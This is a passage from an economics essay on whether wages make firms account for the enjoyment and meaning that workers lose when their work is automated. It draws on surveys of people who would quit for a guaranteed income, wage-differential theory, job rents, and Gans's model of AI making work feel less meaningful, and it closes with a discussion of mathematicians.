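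Twenty percent of respondents turned down every offer, a result that is often quoted. But a slight majority would leave for 80 percent of their salary or less, and about three quarters would leave for 100 percent. By Jacobs's formula, someone who would quit for 80 percent values everything work offers besides pay at a fifth of salary less than life outside work. The median worker would quit for 80 percent, even counting those who refused every offer, yet 81 percent of respondents were satisfied with their jobs. Many people apparently like their jobs well enough but would still give up some pay to be free of them, which fits the British phone survey in which people felt worse at work than almost anywhere else.

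The refusers are harder to interpret. Jacobs didn't offer more than 120 percent, so a refuser might have accepted 125 percent or might not have accepted any amount. Refusers made up 16 percent of the sample in Britain, 18 percent in Denmark and the United States, and 29 percent in India, where the online sample was mostly urban graduates. The share of refusers hardly varied with income.

Someone expecting a promotion might also refuse a guarantee tied to today's salary. Jacobs doubts that this explains much, because workers under 30, who have most of their raises ahead of them, asked for the least on average.

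Careless answering may explain some of the refusals. Jacobs asked workers how important pay, purpose, community and status were to them, and sorted them by what they rated highest. This left 882 workers unclassified, 771 of them because they had rated all four alike. Of the unclassified workers, 32 percent refused every offer, compared with 18 percent of the others (calculated from Jacobs's figures). Some of them may care intensely about everything that work offers, but others may just have been repeating the same answer. Excluding all the unclassified workers lowers the overall share who refused every offer only from 20 to 18 percent, but some of the remaining refusals could be careless too.

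The comparison between types of worker is more useful here than the headline result. Among workers who put purpose, learning and contributing to society first, 23 percent refused every offer, compared with 14 percent of those who put pay first. With other characteristics held fixed, the purpose group also asked for more to leave, by about 1.9 percent of salary among people who accepted some offer and by 4.6 to 5.8 percent when Jacobs included the refusers using the more cautious methods. On a $60,000 salary, that is roughly $1,100 to $3,500 a year. This is similar to the American estimates for independence and social benefit, though the two studies measured quite different things.

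Even this gap doesn't quite measure how much pay people would give up for meaningful work. Jacobs asked people how much purpose matters to them, and those who care about it may still have jobs that lack it. People who put status first also accepted the lowest offers of any group, and 55 percent of them would use a guaranteed income to continue paid work or start a business. The money seems to be more a way for them to get a better job than a reason to stop working.

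People's willingness to stop working also seems to depend on who pays them. In *On Paying Workers to Stop Working*, Pelc asked 3,145 Americans how likely they would be to leave their current job if a lottery prize replaced their income for life, and how likely if a government programme did. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average answers were 6.58 for the lottery and 6.34 for the government programme. In a separate survey of 2,455 Americans, naming the government as the source of a monthly cheque lowered people's willingness to stop working by about half a point, compared with leaving the source unnamed. People who turn down such an offer may therefore be rejecting the source of the money rather than the chance to stop working. Pelc's averages don't show what share of people would quit, so they can't confirm Jacobs's 20 percent, but they also suggest that many workers would at least be tempted.

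### How far to trust the answers

Hypothetical choices between two jobs have proved fairly reliable. Mas and Pallais repeated their call-centre study with imaginary offers and got results consistent with the real ones. Maestas and colleagues, using a survey, found lower values for control over schedules and working from home than Mas and Pallais found with real applicants, so there is no sign there that respondents overstated how much pay they would give up. These decisions are familiar, though, since most workers have compared jobs or at least thought about it.

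Hardly anyone has lived on a guaranteed salary for doing nothing. Jacobs warns that people may overstate their attachment to work when they lose no money by refusing. They may also understate it if they fail to foresee how much they would miss their colleagues or their routine. The refugees in Bangladesh made binding choices, and most were willing to work an extra week for nothing, but they had few other ways to fill the week and were giving up very little money. Jacobs's survey is better evidence that people differ in how attached they are to their jobs than of what any of them would accept.

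### Who has rewarding work

Maestas and colleagues found that good working conditions as a whole go disproportionately to people who are well paid. In their sample, workers with a college degree earned 70 percent more than those without one, and the gap grew to 85 percent once the researchers added the value of working conditions. But much of that value comes from leave and physical comfort, and meaningful work is distributed differently.

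In *What Makes Work Meaningful?*, Zhou, Davies and colleagues report results from the British Skills and Employment Survey 2024, which covered 5,465 workers aged 20 to 65 across the United Kingdom. The survey team asked how often people's jobs gave them the feeling of a job well done, of doing useful work, and of belonging. Three quarters had the feeling of doing useful work always or most of the time, and about 5 percent rarely or never had it. These questions are about meaning, so people could answer "always" about work they don't enjoy.

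The table gives the percentage of workers who always felt they were doing useful work. For pay, skills and support, it compares the bottom and top thirds.

| | Lower group | Higher group |
|---|---|---|
| Men and women | Men, 28 | Women, 34 |
| Age | 20 to 34, about 25 | 55 to 65, 36 |
| Pay | Lowest paid, 34 | Highest paid, 28 |
| Chance to use one's skills | Least, 16 | Most, 42 |
| Support from managers | Least, 19 | Most, 44 |

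Carers and leisure workers scored highest on an index that averaged all three feelings, well ahead of skilled tradespeople, who came second. Managers and professionals were in the middle. Sales and customer service workers scored lowest, with machine operatives and people in elementary jobs also near the bottom. Health, education and construction were the highest-scoring industries, while finance scored about as low as retail and transport.

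The difference between men and women also appears outside Britain. Vanessa Burbano, Olle Folke, Stephan Meier and Johanna Rickne found that Swedish women experience their work as more meaningful than Swedish men do. In the American sample, 39 percent of women and 30 percent of men had frequent chances to benefit their community or society.

Pay was almost unrelated to the British index, with a correlation of 0.03. Low-paid workers chose "always" more often, but the highest and lowest paid had nearly the same average scores. Workers could still be giving up pay for meaning, because two opposing patterns could cancel out. Skilled people may get jobs that are both better paid and more meaningful, while among equally skilled people the more meaningful jobs may pay less. Wage comparisons have the same problem, so it remains unclear whether wage discounts are large enough to restrain automation.

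Zhou and colleagues note that many of the most meaningful jobs, such as social work and healthcare, typically pay modestly. Welfare accounting is biased toward the well paid, so it gives less weight to losses in these jobs. If a carer on $600 a week and a manager on $2,000 would each give up 4 percent of their pay to keep the useful part of their work, losing it would count as $24 a week for the carer and $80 for the manager.

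## Do wages make firms count the enjoyment they automate away?

If people accept lower pay for work they like, a firm will buy a machine to do that work only if it costs less than the lower wage. Firms would then take workers' enjoyment into account without anyone measuring it. This is the best argument for leaving ΔV, the change in the nonwage value of work, out of decisions about automation, and it is correct under the right conditions.

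### When the market gets it right

Adam Smith described the idea in 1776, writing that "the wages of labour vary with the ease or hardship" of the work (quoted in *Non-Wage Amenities*, a survey of the research by Mas, 2025). *The theory of equalizing differences* (Rosen, 1987) sets out the standard modern version. Workers differ in what they like about a job, and employers differ in what it costs them to provide it. Pay adjusts until no worker prefers another job on offer and no employer wants to change its offer. In a fully competitive market, nobody can then become better off without someone else losing.

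Suppose a designer could earn $40 an hour in a job that she neither likes nor dislikes. She enjoys drawing, which is worth $10 an hour to her, so she accepts $30 an hour to draw. A machine could do the drawing for $35 an hour, but the firm doesn't buy it because she costs less.

That is also the best outcome for everyone taken together. The machine would free her to do $40 worth of work elsewhere, but it would cost $35 to run and would destroy $10 of enjoyment, for a net loss of $5. Let w₀ be her pay elsewhere, v the value of her enjoyment and m the cost of the machine. The firm automates if m < w₀ − v, and automation is worthwhile if m + v < w₀. These conditions are the same, so the firm makes the best choice for everyone taken together even if her manager doesn't know or care that she likes drawing.

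If the machine's price falls to $25, the firm buys it and saves $5 an hour. The designer moves to the $40 job, where the extra $10 exactly makes up for the lost enjoyment, so in this market she is no worse off. The theory also covers AI that changes a job without ending it. If the firm keeps her on to check the machine's drawings, which she neither likes nor dislikes, it has to raise her pay to $40 to stop her leaving.

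This argument assumes that the worker knows how her job benefits her. Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, point out that people may undervalue benefits such as the structure that work gives their day. A worker who undervalues them will demand too much pay to stay, so the firm will replace her too readily.

### Two ways to get it wrong

Now suppose a pay scale fixes designers' pay at $40 an hour, and the designer gets the enjoyment on top of the full wage. The machine costs $35 an hour, so the firm buys it and saves $5. The designer finds another job at $40 but loses $10 of enjoyment, which leaves the two of them together $5 an hour worse off.

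She would have taken $34 to keep drawing, and the firm would rather have paid her that than bought the machine, but the pay scale doesn't allow it.

A worker's pay can also depend on other people's tastes. A firm that needs a whole team has to pay enough to attract the last person it hires, called the marginal worker. If that person values the enjoyment at only $2 an hour, everyone on the team earns $38, even if the average member values it at $12. The machine saves the firm $3 an hour. The average worker moves to a $40 job, gains $2 in pay and loses $12 of enjoyment. Together, the firm and the worker are $7 an hour worse off.

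| Dollars per hour | Pay reflects her enjoyment | Pay scale | Marginal worker sets the pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay elsewhere | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Value of enjoyment | 10 | 10 | 12 on average |
| Wage | 30 | 40 | 38 |
| Firm's gain from a $35 machine | −5 | 5 | 3 |
| Worker's loss | 0 | 10 | 10 on average |
| Net effect of automating | −5 | −5 | −7 |
| Does the firm automate? | No | Yes | Yes |

The gap between the marginal worker and the average one causes the $7 loss only when the firm can't cut pay or has to choose one method for the whole team. Otherwise, as in Rosen's frictionless market, the firm could offer $34, lose the people who don't much care for drawing and keep those who love it. With AI, it's quite plausible that the firm would have to choose one method, because people who share deadlines usually end up working the same way, as Smith, the programmer, found.

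The size of the gap depends on how well people sort themselves into work they like. If everyone in a job liked it equally, there would be no gap. Mas judges the evidence for sorting supportive on balance but far from perfect. Sociable people tend to hold jobs that involve more contact with others, but workers who want long hours are hardly more likely to work for firms that offer them. In Mas and Pallais's research, people who already had a formal arrangement to work from home would give up about twice as much pay for it as other workers. Many of them probably value the arrangement far more than the marginal person does.

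A firm that wanted to keep the workers who most enjoy a task on it would first have to find out who they are. Valenzuela-Stookey (2025), in *Automation and Task Allocation Under Asymmetric Information*, models a firm that can't see which of two tasks each worker prefers. Its best approach is to let workers choose a bundle of tasks from a menu and then swap one kind of task for the other at set rates. Automating one task makes the other cheaper to staff if the firm is only slightly uncertain about workers' preferences, but can make it more expensive if the firm knows very little about them. Hidden preferences therefore don't consistently encourage or discourage automation.

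### What keeps pay from adjusting

Most employers don't revise pay whenever a job gets better or worse. A worker can't offer to take a pay cut to keep a task she loves if pay is slow to fall, and the firm can take the task away without paying her more for some time if pay is slow to rise. In Gans's model of workers who care about making a difference, people already in the job bear the loss of meaning under existing wage contracts, up to the amount by which their pay exceeds the least they would stay for.

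Pay sometimes falls when working conditions improve. Mas describes a study of Germany's ban on smoking in bars and restaurants, which gave staff cleaner air. Daily earnings fell by 2.5 percent in "mini-jobs", which are mostly temporary or part-time jobs with capped earnings, where employers can change pay fairly easily. The evidence from more settled jobs is mixed. Random safety inspections in California reduced injuries by 9 percent with no detectable change in payroll, while another study found that inspections lowered hourly wages by 2 to 3 percent. Firms in that second study may have cut wages to cover the cost of repairs, rather than because the jobs had become safer.

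An employer has **wage-setting power** when it can pay a little less than its rivals without losing all its staff. One source of this power is that workers like a particular workplace. Mas cites an estimate that the median worker would give up 4.5 percent of pay to work with a friend, a benefit that a rival firm can't easily match.

Suppose such an employer has ten workers at $30 an hour and has to offer $31 to attract an eleventh. If everyone must get the same rate, hiring the eleventh worker adds $41 an hour to the wage bill, because the other ten each get $1 more. A machine that costs $35 an hour is then cheaper for the employer, even though the eleventh worker would have done the job for $31. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, compare this to a tax on hiring and note that it encourages excessive automation. An employer that could pay each worker the least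 they would accept would avoid this mistake and count everyone's enjoyment in full, because it would save the full value of that enjoyment in wages.

It is unclear how often employers have enough power for this to matter. Firms that cut pay tend to lose their most skilled workers, who have better options. Mas cites research on US companies in which this effect roughly cancelled the incentive to underpay.

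AI takes over single tasks, but employers rarely pay a separate rate for each one. The invented writer from earlier spends 25 hours a week drafting, which she enjoys and values at $4 an hour, and 15 hours checking, which she dislikes and values at −$6 an hour. If she could earn $40 an hour elsewhere, she would accept $39.75 for this mix. Compared with that wage, an AI system that drafts for $38 an hour appears to save the firm $1.75, but it wastes $2 an hour because she would have done the drafting alone for $36.

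A farsighted firm would avoid this because it would foresee that she will want $46 an hour once only the checking is left. Its weekly bill would rise from $1,590 to $1,640 (15 hours of checking at $46 and 25 hours of AI at $38), so it would leave the drafting to her. This works only if her pay will rise and her manager can predict it. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, models pay as following the task in a job that takes the most expertise. If checking takes as much expertise as drafting, that model gives no reason to expect her pay to rise, however much she dislikes the new mix.

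This is probably the most common of the problems, since nearly every job pays one rate for both the tasks workers like and the tasks they dislike. But the research on wages mostly compares whole jobs, so it can't show how much over-automation this causes.

**Job rents.** Of these causes, rents have the best evidence. A rent is pay above the minimum a worker would accept for the job. It can come from bargaining, union contracts or licensing rules, or from an employer who pays extra so that staff will work hard without close supervision. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that between 1980 and 2016, automation in the United States displaced people from jobs that paid them about 35 percent more than they could have earned elsewhere.

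A worker in such a job might earn $54 an hour when her next-best job pays $40. Replacing her with a machine that costs $50 an hour saves the firm $4 and costs her $14. The $14 is a loss to the economy, not merely a transfer to the firm. A firm that has to pay $54 stops hiring when another worker would add less than $54 of output, while the employer paying $40 keeps hiring until another worker adds only $40, so her output falls by $14 when she moves.

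Acemoglu and Restrepo find that cost savings from automation raised US productivity by 3 percent over the period, but that the loss of high-rent jobs cancelled 60 to 90 percent of the gain. They infer the size of the rents from the pay of 500 groups of workers, defined by characteristics such as education and age. In the groups that lost more tasks to machines, pay fell most between the 70th and 95th percentiles, where jobs with rents are likely to be, and less below the 70th.

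Some of that high pay could have been compensation for unpleasant work, in which case workers would have lost less when the work was automated. To check, the researchers adjusted wages using a 1977 survey that asked workers about their conditions and whether their work was meaningful. This lowered the estimated rent from 37 to 28 percent. The survey data are averages for 49 industries, so the adjustment is crude and reveals little about particular tasks. The machines studied were mostly robots and office software, and rents in the jobs that AI affects may be larger or smaller.

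Their model also shows why a firm can't tell rents from unpleasantness. It writes the wage for a task as

w = w_g · μ · ζ

Here w_g is the base pay of the worker's group, μ is the rent multiplier (1 if there is no rent) and ζ is how unpleasant the task is, which would be below 1 for an enjoyable task. The designer on the pay scale has a base of $40, a ζ of 3/4 and a μ of 4/3, so the firm compares the machine's cost with 40 × 3/4 × 4/3 = $40. The welfare comparison leaves out the rent, so it uses 40 × 3/4 = $30.

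**Skills that don't transfer.** Suppose the designer's training is useless elsewhere and her next-best job pays only $25 an hour. She would draw for as little as $15, because she values the enjoyment at $10. If her pay stays at $30 and a machine costs $20, the firm saves $10 an hour by replacing her, while she loses $5 in pay and $10 in enjoyment. If her pay can fall, she might keep the work at $19. That is the efficient result, but she earns $11 an hour less than before, so flexible wages can protect the work while leaving the worker much poorer.

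Beraja and Zorzi, in *Inefficient Automation*, add that displaced workers take a long time to move into new work and can't borrow enough to support themselves in the meantime, which firms don't take into account when they automate. In their model, a government that can't fully relieve this hardship with transfers does best to slow automation. The argument applies equally to jobs that people hated, so it supports slower automation in general rather than special protection for enjoyable work.

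### Why pleasant jobs often seem to pay more

Researchers often find higher pay in pleasant jobs, though they ought to find lower pay if wages reflected enjoyment. Employees who work from home earn about 10 percent more than others with similar education in similar occupations and industries, according to research that Mas reviews, although workers in the call-centre study would have accepted 8 percent less for the option to work from home. The pay discount that Stern found for research disappeared when he compared offers to different biologists, because the strongest candidates got offers with more research and more money.

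Studies of dangerous jobs show how much the method matters. Mas describes one by Lavetti and Schmutte, which had unusually complete records of workplace deaths. They measured the change in log wages associated with one more death a year per 1,000 full-time workers:

| What the comparison accounts for | Change in log wages |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.18 |
| Education, occupation, industry and similar factors | 0.28 |
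| Also fixed differences between workers | 0.04 |
| Also differences between employers | 0.17 |

The theory predicts a positive number. The figure drops in the third row, probably because people who change jobs often move from dangerous, badly paid jobs to safer, better paid ones. Comparing the same person before and after such a move therefore associates safety with higher pay.

Lavetti (2023), in *Compensating Wage Differentials in Labor Markets*, reaches a similar conclusion about the whole field: following workers over time reduced the bias from unmeasured skill but exposed other biases. Bell (2024), in *Job Amenities & Earnings Inequality*, says the wrong signs arise because researchers cannot see which other jobs each worker could have had. Employers can also compensate for a change in ways other than pay. In one study of safety inspections, as much as 40 percent of the adjustment came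 through fringe benefits, which a study of wages alone would miss.

Mas concludes that differences between firms matter a great deal in explaining the wrong signs. If unmeasured skill explained them all, the defence of the market would survive, but more productive firms also share their profits with staff through both higher wages and better conditions. Mas calculates that the home-working figures make sense only if jobs that allow home working are in firms at least 21 percent more productive than others. This kind of profit-sharing is a job rent, so the most likely explanation for the wrong signs is also one of the causes of excessive automation.

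Newer evidence from Denmark fits Rosen's theory better. For *Firm Premia and Match Effects in Pay vs. Amenities*, Anders Humlum and colleagues surveyed 20,000 people who had changed jobs and asked what pay would get them to return to their old job. On average, a move to a job with 10 percent higher pay came with a 5 percent loss in the value of everything else about the job. Higher-paying firms offered better perks and more flexibility, but their jobs also had more stress, a faster pace and a greater risk of layoff, which studies that count only the perks would miss.

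But only 0.7 of those 5 points came from differences between firms. Most of the trade-off was specific to the worker and the job, and some of it may reflect which workers change jobs, since people seldom leave work they like for work they don't unless it pays more. Their higher pay in the new job doesn't show that the old employer was paying them less because they liked it there.

### Don't firms want contented staff anyway?

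A firm that makes its jobs miserable may face resignations and poor work even if wages don't change. *Job Amenity Shocks and Labor Reallocation* (Bagga, Mann and colleagues, 2025) finds that a lasting rise in how much workers valued an amenity, apparently remote work, helps explain the movement between jobs after the pandemic. Workers do leave over things other than pay. In Valenzuela-Stookey's model, the firm avoids overloading its staff for this reason, even with wages fixed.

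The firm counts the designer's lost enjoyment only to the extent that her discontent costs it money. Suppose it keeps her pay at $40 an hour but gives her drawing to a machine, saving $5 an hour. Over a 2,000-hour year, the firm saves $10,000 and she loses enjoyment worth $20,000. The firm will reverse the decision only if it expects her unhappiness to cost it more than $10,000 a year in turnover and lost effort. In Valenzuela-Stookey's model, the firm has to keep each worker's burden below a limit but gains nothing directly from making the work more pleasant than the limit requires.

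Workers can also become more content without becoming more productive. Mas cites research by Freeman and Kleiner on programmes that gave employees more say at work, which employers had adopted to raise productivity and profits. The programmes made workers better off but had a negligible effect on productivity, so a firm that looked only at its output would have little reason to keep them.

Quitting isn't much of a threat, either, when every employer in the trade is adopting the same tools. Even if people leave, the firm can end its turnover problem by replacing them with people who don't mind the new job. And if the firm automates the whole job, it no longer has to keep that worker happy. The need to retain staff is most likely to protect enjoyable tasks when skilled workers are hard to replace and some rival still offers the old kind of work.

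### Unpleasant work that nobody automates

The same failures can leave people doing tasks that a machine ought to do. Suppose an office worker earns $40 an hour in a job she likes on the whole, but would pay $10 to avoid each hour of filing. Her firm turns down a filing machine that costs $45 an hour because she costs $5 less. Avoiding the filing would be worth $10 to her, and she could do other work worth $40, so the firm has passed up a net gain of $5. The writer's firm would make the same mistake about checking. It would reject a $42 machine because the writer costs $39.75, although she would want $46 to do only checking.

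If pay did rise with unpleasantness, this problem would not arise. Acemoglu and Restrepo note that a planner would also automate jobs that pay more because they are dangerous or dull.

The two errors are asymmetric, though. People who can turn down a job usually won't take it unless the pay makes up for its burdens, including their dislike of the work, so whole jobs that pay far too little to do so should be fairly rare. A hated task can more easily survive inside an otherwise good job, because the other tasks keep the worker there. The marginal-worker problem leads firms to automate too much whether people like the work or hate it. The last person hired is always the one who likes the job least, or hates it most, so everyone else would have done it for less.

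Judging by how people in the British phone survey felt at work, workers may still hate many of the hours they spend in tolerable jobs. A firm that chooses what to automate by hourly cost alone will leave some of those hours in place and remove other hours that its staff would have paid to keep.

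## Can AI make work less rewarding without replacing the worker?

In most of the examples so far, a machine made people worse off only after it took over some of the work. The exception was the translator who knows that a machine could do her job. In Gans's 2026 model, she still values the usefulness of her work but gets less reward from the difference she makes by doing it herself.

*AI Takes the Meaning First* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post about the model, explains that this difference depends on the "perceived fallback", the value a worker thinks would exist if she hadn't done the work herself. Before the machine, the fallback might have been a slower process, a weaker colleague or no translation at all.

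In simplified notation, the meaning she gets from an hour's work is

meaning = a·y + b·(y − f)

where y is the value of the output, f is the perceived fallback, and a and b are how much she cares about usefulness and about her own contribution. Suppose, with invented numbers, that y is $8, a is ½ and b is 1, and that she thinks nobody else would do the translation, so f is zero. She gets $4 of meaning from usefulness and $8 from her own contribution. When she learns of a machine that would do equally well, f rises to $8 and the second term drops to zero. Her readers are still getting the same translation, so the $4 remains.

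This kind of harm depends on what the worker believes about the machine, so it can occur if she has seen a convincing video of one that never leaves the laboratory. It doesn't occur if she hasn't heard of the machine, even if the machine works.

### Who bears the loss

Suppose the translator could earn $40 an hour in another job that has no meaning for her. She values the meaning she gets from translating at $12 an hour, so she will do it for $28. The firm keeps her because a machine that could do the work would cost $33 an hour to run. Then an outside developer demonstrates the machine in public. The value of the meaning she gets from translating falls from $12 to $4 an hour, so she now needs $36 to stay.

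If pay adjusts fully, the firm bears the whole loss. It pays the translator $8 more for the same translations, and she is as well off as before because the extra pay makes up for the lost meaning. Profits fall by as much as wages rise, so their total stays the same and doesn't reflect the $8 loss.

Workers bear some of the loss if pay adjusts only partly. Suppose the firm had been paying her $32, which is $4 more than she needed to stay. When she loses $8 of meaning, the firm has to raise her pay to $36 to keep her. The raise makes up for $4 of her loss, so she and the firm each bear half.

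### How the loss helps to sell the machine

Before the demonstration, the firm wouldn't have used the machine even with a free licence, because running it cost $5 an hour more than employing the translator. Afterwards, the firm can either pay her $36 an hour or run the machine for $33, so the developer can charge up to $3 an hour for a licence.

The table assumes that pay adjusts fully. The cost to society of a translation is what people give up to get it done. For a human translator, that is the $40 of work she could have done elsewhere, minus what the meaning she gets from translating is worth to her.

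| Dollars per hour | She translates, machine unknown | She translates, machine known | Machine translates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her pay | 28 | 36 | 40, in another job |
| Firm's cost | 28 | 36 | up to 36 |
| Developer's fee | 0 | 0 | up to 3 |
| Cost to society | 28 | 36 | 33 |

If the firm buys the machine at the highest fee, it loses $8 an hour and the developer gains $3. The worker moves to the $40 job and is no better or worse off. Together the three are $5 an hour worse off, but the developer will still want to build the machine if the fees bring in more than it costs to develop. This is an example of Gans's meaning externality.

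In this example, demonstrating the machine causes the harm, not selling it. Once the worker knows about the machine, using it costs society $33 and keeping her costs $36, so forbidding the firm to buy it would cost society $3 more.

The same thing happens whenever the machine costs between $28 and $36 to run. A machine that costs less than $28 would be worth using anyway, but its developer still profits from the lost meaning. If it cost $20, the firm would pay up to $8 for a licence while she was willing to work for $28, and up to $16 once she needed $36. If it cost more than $36, nobody would buy it, but a convincing demonstration would still make her work less meaningful, a loss worth $8 an hour to her.

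A firm that invented the machine for its own use would behave differently. It now pays $28 for its translations and would pay either $36 or $33 if it revealed the machine, so it is better off not revealing it. But this firm considers only the meaning that its own translators would lose. If news of the machine spread, translators at other firms would also find their work less meaningful, and the inventor would have no more reason to care about them than an outside developer has.

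The firm could in principle pay the developer to keep quiet, since silence is worth $8 an hour to the firm and the sale is worth only $3 to the developer. But the developer would have to make this deal with every employer of translators, and so would every rival who could build something similar. Rivalry also limits how much harm any one developer can do. Most programmers have already heard that AI can write code, so one more demonstration probably does them little further harm.

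### Better machines and louder publicity

Technical quality and publicity both raise the fee, but Gans finds that only quality improves the output. If the machine's translations became worth $1 an hour more, the developer could charge $1 more and society would be $1 better off. Now suppose the translator at first half-believes the publicity and loses $4 of meaning, so that she needs $32. The machine still can't compete at $33. A more persuasive launch of the same machine would take away the other $4 and raise the fee from nothing to $3.

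According to SmarterArticles, the model also allows a task that people once found meaningful to become a better target for automation than an equally productive task they never cared about. This requires a stronger reaction than the one in the example, where translating at $36 an hour is still cheaper to staff than a neutral task at $40. If each page also reminded the translator unpleasantly that nobody needed her to write it, and she would pay $6 an hour to avoid that feeling, she would want $42. The firm would do better to automate the translating first. No study yet shows how often people's feelings reverse so completely.

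### Lost meaning or fear of losing the job

Gans's argument depends on people finding their work less meaningful because a machine could do it, even if they are certain to keep the job. Most surveys can't isolate this effect, because people who think a machine could replace them are usually also afraid that it will.

Yang (2026), in *Perception of AI-induced occupational replacement risk and withdrawal behavior*, recruited 443 full-time employees through social media such as WeChat and surveyed them three times at four-week intervals. The first survey asked how likely AI was to replace their occupation and how bad that would be for them. People who saw a greater risk tended to find their work less meaningful in the second survey. Perceived risk had a correlation of −0.24 with meaning and 0.64 with job insecurity, so it accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in meaning and 41 percent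 of the variation in insecurity. Yang measured meaning only once, so people who already found their work less meaningful may have been more inclined to believe that AI could do it.

The workers who saw more risk also reported putting in less effort and thinking about leaving. Job insecurity accounted for more of this link than lost meaning did (0.14 against 0.09), although both effects were weaker among workers who were more confident with new technology.

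A study found that worry can also make people work too much. SmarterArticles describes the study, published in *Frontiers in Public Health* on 24 November 2026, as a two-wave survey of employees in information and communication technology. Those who saw a greater risk that AI would displace them were more prone to "defensive workaholism", overworking to protect their position, which in turn was associated with burnout. The pattern was strongest among people who found their work most meaningful. *Трудоголизм связали с угрозой автоматизации* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ on what appears to be the same study, gives the sample as 337 IT employees in China.

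The study is good reason to worry about the health of people with the most meaning to lose, and rather weak evidence that knowing about the machine has made their work feel pointless. They were hit hardest, which seems to support Gans. But someone who feels that nothing depends on them has less reason to stay late. Long hours make more sense for a person who still loves the work and is afraid of losing it.

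Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026), in *When AI Does the Work*, removed the fear of job loss by running an experiment in which nobody's job was at stake. They asked 1,511 people in the United States and 2,117 in the Netherlands to help choose a slogan for a campaign encouraging people to drink more water. Everyone rated the same three slogans, but the researchers told a random subset that a human professional had written them and the rest that an AI system had. The AI label lowered the meaning people found in the task by about 0.07 standard deviations, a small effect. It also reduced the share who offered a slogan of their own by 3.4 percentage points, against an average of about 26 percent. Most of that drop came from the Dutch sample.

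The result is in the direction Gans would predict, but perhaps for another reason. People thought the slogans were worse when they carried the AI label. That should have made a human contribution seem more necessary, yet fewer people offered one. They may have cared less about a campaign that nobody seemed to have put much effort into. Nikolova and colleagues also mention an experiment by Abel and Johnson in which an AI label increased people's effort on a later reading task, so it isn't settled whether such labels raise or lower effort.

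A 2025 study by Giuntella and others, cited by Nikolova and colleagues, found that working in an occupation exposed to AI was generally unrelated to satisfaction with jobs or with life. If knowing that a machine could do their work hurt most workers badly, those in the most exposed occupations should have been less satisfied. But many people in the study may not have known they were exposed, and AI has become far more capable since.

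Gans also draws on a 2024 study of industrial robots. SmarterArticles reports that the number of robots in 20 European countries rose by an average of 389 percent between 2005 and 2020, and that a rise of this size was associated with a 3.5 percent fall in how meaningful the average worker found the job. But because those robots were already in use in the factories, they could have made the remaining tasks duller, which would lower meaning even if nobody minded being replaceable.

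Workers' beliefs about AI do seem to depend on more than what the technology can do. Gallup found that employees with similar exposure to AI often differ in how much they worry about it. Those who strongly agreed that their organization cares about their wellbeing were about six or seven percentage points less likely to fear displacement, as were those who strongly agreed that they feel respected. This fits Gans's distinction between a machine's real ability and workers' awareness of it, although Gallup, too, asked about fear.

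### Being needed

In *Why AI's gains could come with a burnout cost* (The Straits Times, 2026), Jennifer Jordan quotes an executive who told a class she was teaching, "Sometimes, I wonder why I bother going to work at all." Jordan writes that the executive could no longer see where a person fitted in as machines took on more of the job's defining tasks, and that this wasn't burnout in the usual sense. The feeling is close to the one in Gans's model, except that here machines were already doing some of the work.

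But most workers were replaceable long before AI. Bookkeepers know that if they resign, the firm will hire someone else. In the formula above, f would already be close to y for nearly everyone in a large occupation, so a machine could take away very little. Yet British carers, who work alongside many others with the same skills, reported some of the most meaningful work in the country. Perhaps being useful matters much more to most people than being indispensable.

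Or perhaps people can accept being replaceable by one another as long as somebody has to do the work. The psychologist Tahira Probst makes a similar distinction in research that 张 (2026) describes in *AI与人*. A bartender whose bar closes can tend another bar, while a medical transcriptionist whose work AI has taken over may find no such jobs left. Probst and colleagues surveyed workers across 18 industries and found that those who feared for their whole occupation reported more lateness and idle web browsing, and were readier to excuse such behavior. The link was stronger in finance and insurance, where AI could do more of the work, than in forestry or construction. If people care about belonging to an occupation that the world needs, a machine can take that from them in a way that a rival bookkeeper can't. The survey measured misconduct rather than meaning, so it doesn't test this directly.

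### The mathematicians' case

Mathematics is a hard case because much of a proof's contribution depends on its being first. A mathematician who proves something an AI system has already proved may find the thinking just as absorbing, but the proof adds little to mathematics.

After AI's run of proofs in 2026, an economist who did "not look forward to sharing the apparent fate of mathematicians" built a small model of the problem in *What if people value their work mattering?*. In this model, people care about their consumption and their marginal product, which is the extra output that a bit more of their labour adds. The economist uses marginal product as an admittedly imperfect proxy for how much their work matters. As AI spreads, well-being dips at first, and it recovers only if extra consumption can make up for their work mattering less.

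Whether AI leaves a worker better off can depend on how consumption and mattering combine to produce well-being, as an invented example shows. Suppose a mathematician starts with 10 units of consumption, c, and 10 units of mattering, m. AI then raises c to 1,000 and cuts m to 4. If well-being is the simple average of the two, it rises from 10 to 502. But if it is 2/(1/c + 1/m), which makes each of limited use without the other, it falls from 10 to just under 8, and more consumption can't bring it above 8 while m stays at 4.

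The economist argued only that the second outcome is possible. It looks unlikely for most workers, at least at present incomes. In Jacobs's survey, a slight majority said they would leave their jobs for 80 percent of their salary or less, so they can't think that mattering at work is irreplaceable. Mathematicians may be different, since many could have earned more in finance or software.

Commenters on the post disagreed about what mathematicians have lost. One described people who had spent decades on a problem, reasonably believing they had an edge, and had suddenly gone "from an aspiring Mozart to an aspiring Salieri". They could appreciate and explain AI's discoveries but not make their own. Society could keep paying them, the commenter wrote, but couldn't give them back the chance to discover things and get the credit. Another replied that mathematicians still decide which results are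 worth having, because AI can find a path from one statement to another but can't tell whether it means anything. A third asked how long that would last.

Nobody in the exchange describes losing interest in their own mathematics because of AI, so the exchange shows what mathematicians might have lost but not that they feel the loss.

Part of the disagreement is about what makes work meaningful. If the meaning comes from achievements a person can take credit for, an AI system that solves the problems first removes nearly all of it. But if it comes from taking part in a long-running practice, with its own standards and discussions among colleagues, a mathematician can still do that after the famous problems are solved. People who would rather understand a proof than get credit for it might even enjoy having so many new ones to read.

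### Meaning that rests on a mistake

The translator may have been wrong about her own importance. According to SmarterArticles, Gans counts the meaning people experience as part of their welfare, even when it depends on a belief that an honest demonstration would correct. Many people would object that a false belief isn't worth protecting just because it is comforting.

The answer can change whether a machine is worth using. Suppose that $3 of the $8 she got from making a difference came from overestimating how hard it would be to replace her with another translator. If only well-founded meaning counts, the true cost of her work was $31 rather than $28, so using the $33 machine wastes $2 an hour instead of $5. If more than $5 came from the mistake, the machine is an improvement.

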